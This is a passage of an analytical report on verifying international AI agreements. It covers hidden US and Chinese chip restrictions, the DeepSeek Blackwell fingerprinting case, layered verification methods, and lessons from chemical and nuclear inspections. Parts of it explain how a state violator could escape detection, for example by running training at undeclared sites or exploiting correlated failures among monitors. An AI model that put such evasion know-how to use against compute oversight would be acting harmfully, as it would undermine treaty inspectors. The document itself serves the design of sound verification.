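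Those cases concerned paragraph (b). Paragraph (a) is worded even more broadly, and no panel appears to have settled how far it lets a government keep a restriction secret. If the parties to an AI agreement copied paragraph (a), each could keep secret any chip restriction it considered sensitive. They don't have to copy it, because Article XXI limits only the duties in the GATT itself.

On 12 December 2022, China requested WTO consultations, the first stage of a dispute, over American restrictions on advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment. The US Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists claims under Articles X and XI, among others. In January 2026 the office still listed the case as pending, with no entry later than February 2023. China doesn't appear to have asked for a panel, so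 nobody has ruled on the controls.

Even if China won, the ruling might change little, because the US could appeal and a panel's ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* explains that the body has no members because the US withholds approval of new ones. The US has already appealed the steel rulings this way.

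### Nvidia's filing of April 2025

Nvidia had slowed down its H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay within published US limits. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages in a securities filing on 15 April and warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. The Commerce Department confirmed the requirement the same day and said it also covered AMD's MI308 chip.

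The restriction was secret for six days. It came out because publicly traded American companies have to tell investors about matters that could significantly affect their finances. A private company, or one that expected to lose only a few million dollars, might not have disclosed it.

The same thing had happened in August 2022, when Nvidia took five days to disclose a letter requiring licences for its A100 and H100 chips. The government published a general rule about six weeks later. In August 2025, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, and that no published regulation required this. Disclosures under US securities law have therefore repeatedly revealed chip restrictions that the government had not published under trade law.

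### The Chinese instructions of 2025 and 2026

Information about Chinese purchasing guidance has come mostly from unnamed sources. In August 2025, after Washington agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip again, Chinese officials began urging companies to avoid it. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* reports that the industry ministry asked big companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to explain why they had chosen the H20 over Chinese chips. China's internet regulator had announced on 31 July that it had questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20, but it didn't publish a ban on buying the chip.

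Two people told Reuters in November 2025 that guidance had banned foreign chips from state-funded data centres. They said projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel orders for them. The sources didn't know whether the guidance applied nationally or only in some provinces.

Reports on whether China would allow H200 imports changed within a week. On 7 January 2026, The Information reported that China had told companies to pause their orders. The next day, Bloomberg reported that China expected to approve imports within the quarter. By 13 January, officials had told some companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

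Reuters' sources added that officials had summoned companies that day and told them not to buy the chip unless "necessary". Customs officers had been told not to let it in. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* quotes one source calling this "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and didn't define "necessary", which left them free to relax the rule without announcing it.

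| Restriction | Who disclosed it | What the government confirmed | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence requirement for the H20 | Nvidia, in a securities filing | The requirement, on the day of the filing | 6 days |
| Chinese pressure not to buy the H20 | Unnamed sources | Security questions to Nvidia, but no order | Probably weeks |
| Chinese ban in state-funded data centres | Two unnamed sources | Apparently nothing | Unknown |
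| Chinese limits on the H200 | Unnamed sources | Apparently nothing | About a day after the meetings |

Three news organisations reported separately on the H200, so it is likely that officials intervened. The terms are much less certain, because the policy may have changed from day to day or each source may have known only part of it. If customs officers refused the chips, the restriction would probably pass both of the 1988 panel's tests. The Decoder also reports that officials considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a set share of Chinese chips. This could count as a "mixing regulation", which is on the WTO's list of measures to notify.

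The instructions leaked quickly partly because many companies received them and stood to lose from them. A secret shared by a few negotiators can last for years. In 1983, a Japanese official promised American negotiators in a confidential note that MITI would "encourage" the main Japanese chip users to buy more American chips. The economist Douglas Irwin reports this, citing a 1988 book by Clyde Prestowitz, one of the Americans who received the note.

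In *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan accepted the American industry's expectation that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would grow to slightly above 20% in five years. Kunkel's *Semiconductor agreement* calls this a secret numerical target. The US told the 1988 panel that there was no secret understanding on preferential access for American companies. That may have been literally true, since the letter covered all foreign companies, but the panel's findings on market access don't mention the 20% figure. The two governments published the figure in a 1991 agreement.

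### Why falling imports don't prove an order

Nvidia's sales of H20 chips fell by 99%, from about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The US had required export licences since April, and China had been discouraging purchases since the summer. The company's accounts can't show how much of the fall each government caused. Nvidia's finance chief blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

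Orders can also mislead, because they may go unfilled when supply is short, even without a restriction. Asia Financial reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. Even if both governments had allowed every sale, Nvidia would have had to make at least 1.3 million more chips to fill the orders.

Customs data can show when imports fell and where the goods came from. But the data may not separate the H200 from other chips, and a server assembled in Malaysia may be recorded as a Malaysian product. Analysts can learn more from the figures by considering what else they would expect to see under each possible explanation for the fall.

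| Possible cause | What outsiders should also see |
|---|---|
| Exporter's licence requirement | Buyers keep ordering, but the supplier can't ship |
| Order not to buy | Many buyers cancel within days of each other, while buyers elsewhere keep ordering |
| Shortage of chips | Deliveries to other countries fall too |
| Preference for domestic chips | Domestic sales rise, and smuggled foreign chips lose their extra value |

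These signs can overlap, because a government that tells companies to buy domestic chips will also raise domestic sales. They can also appear without a restriction. For example, many buyers may cancel at once because a better chip is about to be released.

The 1988 panel had the same difficulty with prices. According to European prices in yen in the report's appendices, a common Japanese memory chip became 14% cheaper between September 1986 and July 1987. According to another set of prices, in dollars, the chip cost the same in late July 1987 as in mid-September 1986. The panel concluded that the data were unclear, and based its ruling mainly on what MITI had done and what Japan had said about it.

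Suppliers can provide more direct evidence, such as an order cancellation that mentions official guidance or a customs notice refusing a shipment. Their general complaints are weaker evidence. SIA (2025), a submission by the American chip industry's association to the US trade representative, alleges that central, provincial and local governments in China all impose domestic chip requirements. The association's members would gain from American pressure on China, so other governments should ask to see the tenders or instructions behind the claim.

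Suppliers can also restrict sales themselves. In July 2026, Nvidia more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how, in November, the company reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Trade law doesn't cover restrictions that a company adopts out of its own caution. But if US officials had privately demanded the 51% rule, it could be an undisclosed export restriction. The sales figures would look the same in both cases.

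### When a state promises to restrict chips

An AI agreement might also require governments to restrict chips, for example by refusing exports to data centres that don't accept inspectors. The other parties would then need to know whether each government enforces its published rules, since officials could quietly approve every application or tell customs officers to ignore violations.

| Evidence | What it can show | What usually stays secret |
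|---|---|---|
| Licence statistics | How many applications officials approved and refused | Buyers, quantities and reasons |
| Prosecutions | That the state acts on some violations | Open investigations and cases it dropped |
| End-use checks | Whether chips were at the declared site on the day of the visit | The choice of sites and most results |

A government may be restricting chip sales even if its licence statistics show no refusals, because exporters may not apply for sales that they expect it to refuse. Inspectors would need to see individual applications to tell whether this is happening. In the US, the Export Control Reform Act generally keeps applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

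Prosecutions are better evidence that officials are trying to enforce the restrictions, because the accused can contest the facts in open court. But a rise in cases can mean more enforcement or more smuggling. The Supermicro case suggests both that American prosecutors pursue large cases and that a great deal of equipment had already left the country. Prosecutions also come too late to stop a training run that takes three months.

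In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. If 5% of buyers had passed their chips on to someone else, 59 visits chosen at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 - 0.95^59). Agencies normally choose suspicious buyers instead, which finds more violations per visit but provides less evidence about the other buyers.

The officials can visit a buyer only if its government lets them in. Under a US policy from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, the Commerce Department can start adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes exports to the buyer harder. After another 60 days, it can start moving the buyer to the stricter Entity List. Both lists are public, so outsiders learn about some of the failed checks even though the reports of the visits are secret.

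A rival government would need more than this. The parties could let inspectors see all licences in confidence, pick 59 at random and follow the chips to the buyers' sites. This would test whether officials and buyers followed the licence conditions, but it would miss smuggled chips, which have no licence. Inspectors would still need the factories' production records and a registry of chip locations to find those.

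## Judging the evidence and deciding that a violation occurred

Suppose a country's chip accounts are short by 12,000. A month later, an engineer tells inspectors that colleagues logged a job under a false name, and a data centre turns out to use more electricity than its declared work can explain. Each could be innocent, and somebody has to decide whether together they show a violation.

A sign is good evidence if it is much more likely when a state is cheating than when it isn't:

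odds after the sign = odds before x (chance of the sign if the state is cheating / chance if it isn't)

If the inspectors start with a 5% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 19, and think such a gap is ten times as likely in a cheating state as in a compliant one, finding it raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. An equally strong tip from the engineer raises the probability to 84%, and an equally strong electricity reading raises it to 98%. But if the engineer only guessed at the job after hearing about the missing chips, the tip adds almost nothing. Nobody has the data to measure these ratios for AI, but the calculation is still useful because it shows how much a conclusion depends on whether the signs are independent.

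### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as the operator described it?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
4. Does anyone have a large stock of undeclared chips?

They then sort methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to be enough to answer all four questions, so every additional layer is a backup.

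| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Work that appears in a chip's log but not in the declaration | Rivals may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic that the declared work can't explain | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the declared jobs account for | Smaller runs can hide in the measurement error |
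| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows about, including secret sites | A small, loyal team may not talk |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict the records or one another | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Power meters can't find undeclared buildings, so to answer the fourth question, the technical layers also need either a way to track chips from the factory or servers that stop working when their use violates the rules.

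The layers that rely on people can also protect the technical ones. A state that wanted to plant a flaw in a chip would need help from designers and factory staff. One of the 18 experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Another estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students. Inspectors could plausibly identify the leading ones and give them a safe way to report.

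Satellite images, financial audits and suppliers' records are only supplements in this scheme, because a determined violator could get around them. Doing so may expose the violator in other ways, however. An undersea data centre, for example, would be invisible from orbit, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees could reveal the project.

The paper is a working draft that had not been peer reviewed. Its most useful idea may be the rule that a verification system is only about as good as its ability to detect the violation that is hardest to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of hidden runs at declared sites but only 20% at undeclared ones, a sensible violator will use an undeclared site, and adding another sensor to the declared data centres won't help. The rule is approximate, since a violator might also split the work between declared and undeclared sites.

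AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident. It compares hiding an unapproved run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison may be fair for a declared data centre, but inspectors there won't see a run at an undeclared site.

### When three methods fail together

The usual argument for several methods rests on a simple formula:

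chance that all of them miss = miss rate 1 x miss rate 2 x miss rate 3

If three methods each miss half of all violations and fail independently, together they miss 0.5 x 0.5 x 0.5, or 12.5%. Independence is the weak assumption. If every failure has the same cause, all three methods miss the same violations and the combined miss rate stays at 50%.

Real systems probably fall in between. Suppose a shared cause defeats all three methods in 20% of cases, they fail independently in the rest, and each misses half of violations overall. The combined miss rate is then 24%, almost twice the 12.5% expected if the methods were fully independent.

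A single failure can defeat several detection methods at once. If the list of chips is incomplete, sensors, taps and chip logs will all be missing from the same undeclared site. Taps and sensors may both send their data to one secure cluster for analysis, so anyone who corrupts the cluster defeats both. If that cluster uses the same model of chip as the data centre, a flaw that the manufacturer planted could affect both the chips' logs and the tests meant to check them. The host government can also shut out every inspector on the same day, as Russia did under New START.

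Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent. Independence is easier to accept between a power meter and a whistleblower than among the three layers that rely on people: whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence. A violator who confides in only 20 carefully chosen people weakens all three.

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. The table assumes three independent methods that each detect 50% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of honest sites.

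| Signs required before inspectors act | Violations detected | Honest sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 87.5% | 14% |
| Any two | 50% | 0.7% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.01% |

Requiring two signs of a violation detects no more violations than a single method would, but it produces about a seventh as many false alarms. An agreement could require one sign to justify a question and two to justify an inspection.

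### Catching a run before it ends

If inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting a hidden run in any 30 days, they will catch a 29-day run about one time in ten and a 290-day run 64% of the time (1 - 0.9^(290/30)). A violator with more chips can finish a run sooner, which leaves inspectors less time to detect it.

The calculation assumes that a large run is no easier to notice than a small one. If the monthly chance of detection instead rose in proportion to the number of chips, the violator would gain nothing by using more chips to finish sooner. The table compares the two assumptions for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

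| Chips | Length of run | Detected if size makes no difference | Detected if the chance grows with the number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 290 days | 64% | 64% |
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 10% | 64% |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 1% | 64% |

Random checks of chip logs fit the last column better, because a faster run leaves traces on more chips. Tips from insiders probably fit the column before it better, since a run with ten times the chips doesn't need ten times the engineers, and people take time to decide to talk.

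Nuclear inspectors set deadlines for detecting missing material by how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, within a year. On the same principle, the deadline for 10,000 H100s would be the time they need to reach the limit on training compute, which is 29 days for a limit of 10^25 FLOP and three days for 10^24.

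If a training run is detected only after it ends, the model already exists. Inspectors can remove plutonium and weigh it, but they can't prove that every copy of a model is gone, because a 200-gigabyte model fits on a cheap portable drive.

Late detection is still useful. Running the model for millions of users or training it further takes many chips, which inspectors can look for. Other states can prepare for what the model can do, or drop their own limits. A government that expects exposure within a year may also decide that cheating isn't worth the penalty, unless it thinks the model would protect it from punishment by then.

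How much a delay in discovering a violation matters depends on what the agreement is for. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could block a given capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They suggest using verification to ensure that the newest capabilities are understood and used for defence before they spread. An agreement with that aim could still work if a violation were discovered two months late, but a ban on superintelligence could not.

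### What is known about DeepSeek's chips

Outsiders have already tried to settle a case of undisclosed compute involving the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These chips succeeded the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and exporting them to China requires an American licence.

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* relayed the first detailed allegation on 10 December 2025. Unnamed sources had told The Information that smugglers brought the chips in through countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. They said that data centres there installed the chips, which passed an inspection before the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China. Nvidia called the smuggling claims "far-fetched", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*.

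On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, The Straits Times). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and expected the company to remove technical signs of them. But the official wouldn't say how the US knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

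DeepSeek didn't respond, and this time Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised American export controls in general. The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* adds that Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the ministry wasn't aware of the circumstances. None of these replies confirms or denies the claim.

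The official was presumably talking about DeepSeek's V4, which came out in April with its parameters free to download. On 12 November, the research group Unemployment Labs published the first technical evidence, in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on the chip that generates them. Some traces of that arrangement survive training. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and chip layouts for any that matched the traces in V4. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwell chips, and the researchers reproduced the match for the smaller version on a real Blackwell chip.

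The matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. In a search of that size, the strongest match expected by chance is about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. For each of the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell, the strongest evidence was at least 49 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The newest Alibaba and Tencent models for which it gave a result matched Hopper, so it doesn't find Blackwell in every model.

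The evidence is much weaker on what happened after those random numbers were generated. Barik explains in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the chip used to set the starting values may not have done the training. DeepSeek's own documents don't resolve this. Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* notes that DeepSeek has reportedly also trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, without saying so in its model descriptions or technical reports.

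The chips may not have been in China either. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Chinese companies often use data centres abroad, so the findings don't necessarily mean that anyone broke export law. The American rules meant to close this "remote access loophole" (Wright, 2026, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*) came seven months after V4's release.

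| Claim | Public evidence in December 2026 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek had access to Blackwells | Strong traces in the published model | A repeat of the analysis by another team |
| Blackwells did the training | A plausible inference from the same traces | DeepSeek's job logs, or a cloud company's bills |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | One unnamed official's statement | An inspection that compares serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records |
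| Smugglers brought them to China | Unnamed sources | Shipping and resale records for those serial numbers |
| Somebody broke US export law | Not enough to say | The location, the route and a court ruling |

The official's claim about access now looks right. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had made a similar claim about another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, whose newest models also matched Blackwell. This is a reason to take the officials' other statements more seriously, but it doesn't confirm the location. The official's statement and the article in The Information may also share a source.

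The case is a poor guide to finding a secret run, because the analysis depends on a published model. Unemployment Labs estimates that training the larger V4 took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells two to three months, or very roughly 10^25 FLOP. A state hiding a run of that size would be unlikely to publish the model. Even in this case, the official spoke when the model was nearly ready, and the technical evidence came seven months after its release. China also hadn't promised anyone that DeepSeek would avoid these chips, so any violation would be of American law.

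### From an alarm to a finding

Under an agreement, the next step would be to ask DeepSeek's government for an explanation. Baker and colleagues list increasingly burdensome options for unclear cases: requesting clarification, opening a focused investigation, monitoring one site more intrusively, temporarily pausing some chips, and imposing partial penalties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-known procedure for such an investigation. A member can ask another to clarify a suspicious matter and should get an answer within ten days. It can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The inspected state can't refuse, and the convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

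The inspected state can still use managed access to protect secrets. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and then has up to 108 hours before it must let them inside the site. In those five days, 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP and go back to serving customers. An AI inspection would therefore have to rely on evidence the operator could no longer change, such as hashes of network traffic that inspectors already held.

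No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, even though governments have accused one another of violations. One reason may be that an accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. A right that nobody has used in almost 30 years may not deter anyone, so an AI agreement might do better to require a few short-notice inspections every year, whether or not anyone is under suspicion.

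The IAEA went through most of the steps with North Korea. In 1992 its samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked for explanations, found them unconvincing, and in February 1993 requested a special inspection of two undeclared sites, which North Korea refused. On 1 April the agency's board found the country in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council.

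The inspectors never entered the two sites, but the board could still act because North Korea had a duty to let them in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise make refusing inspection a violation in itself and treat it as a sign of a more serious violation. An innocent state might then have to choose between exposing a military secret and looking guilty.

The Security Council would be of little use in judging disputes between the United States and China, since both can veto its resolutions. A joint secretariat could establish the facts, but each government would probably decide for itself whether a violation had occurred. War on the Rocks suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences should be. That would at least stop a government from setting the standard after seeing the evidence.

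Pausing the suspect chips during an investigation would solve much of the timing problem. Idling 100,000 H100s for two weeks would cost about $67 million in lost rent, at $2 per chip per hour. The parties could set up a fund to compensate operators who turn out to be innocent. Requiring the accuser to pay into it would also discourage careless accusations.

Deciding that a violation occurred also requires deciding who is responsible. A company might have trained the model without its government's knowledge, or a customer might have misled a cloud company. Baker and colleagues propose using reporting duties to tell these cases apart. Governments and cloud companies should normally notice a violation in their own territory or on their own chips before foreign inspectors do. If they report it, suspicion falls on the company or customer. If they don't, they may be complicit, or they may have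 missed it.

Possible responses to a violation include sanctions, export controls, the accuser ending its own restraint and, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks. Even a well-supported finding may not restore compliance. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty, and its NATO allies later agreed. Russia denied it throughout, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. A 1994 deal froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, but the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

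### How much doubt is tolerable

How sure a government needs to be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost:

probability needed to act = cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

If missing a violation would be nine times as bad as accusing an innocent state, the government should act once the probability of a violation reaches 10%. That threshold rises to 90% if a false accusation would be nine times as bad as a missed violation. Two governments could therefore agree that the probability is 34% and reasonably disagree about what to do. Engineers can estimate the probability, but they can't tell a government how much weight to give each mistake.

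In the test-ban talks of 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Suppose ten tremors looked suspicious each year and one of them was a secret nuclear test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 30% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 70% chance. If the Soviet Union tested once a year for three years, the chance of catching it at least once would be 66% with three inspections a year and 97% with seven.

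Deciding whether 66% was enough was a political choice that depended on how much harm a few secret tests could do. The United States had earlier asked for as many as 20 inspections a year, so the amount of doubt it would tolerate had already changed a lot. An AI agreement would involve the same kind of bargaining, but a good chance of catching the third hidden run would be of little use if a single run could give a lasting advantage.

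### Two readings of the nuclear record

Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews the strongest verification systems for three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Russian weapons, and bans on testing. It found no known major failures in these systems, but found that weaker, earlier ones had missed important violations.

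| Evidence | Optimistic reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest systems have no known major failure | Verification can work between rivals | Few states are known to have tried to cheat, and nobody can count violations that stayed hidden |
| Earlier inspections repeatedly missed undeclared sites | Other sources exposed the programmes, or states abandoned them, before they produced a weapon | Inspectors concentrated on declared sites, as most AI proposals do |
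| Strong systems grew out of weak ones | An incomplete AI system is worth starting | The improvements came after failures, and took years |
| Rivals accepted inspectors at sensitive sites | Governments can get used to intrusion | They were often protecting a balance, which may not exist in AI |

The sceptics have a good point about the small number of attempts. If three states tried to cheat and the inspectors caught all three, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37% (at the 95% confidence level). Uranium and plutonium are also rare and radioactive, so inspectors can find traces of them years later, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other.

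The case for optimism about AI verification doesn't depend on it being perfect. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators solved. That preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an early, limited system with the legal powers to expand. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they agreed to inspections of the more important long-range ones. But the study deals with checks built into chips, so its optimistic conclusion applies mainly to chips that inspectors can find.

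Iraq is the hardest case for those who are optimistic about detecting violations. It came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and they learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA approved much stronger inspection rules six years later, in 1997. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell by a factor of three every year, it would fall by a factor of about 700 over a similar delay.
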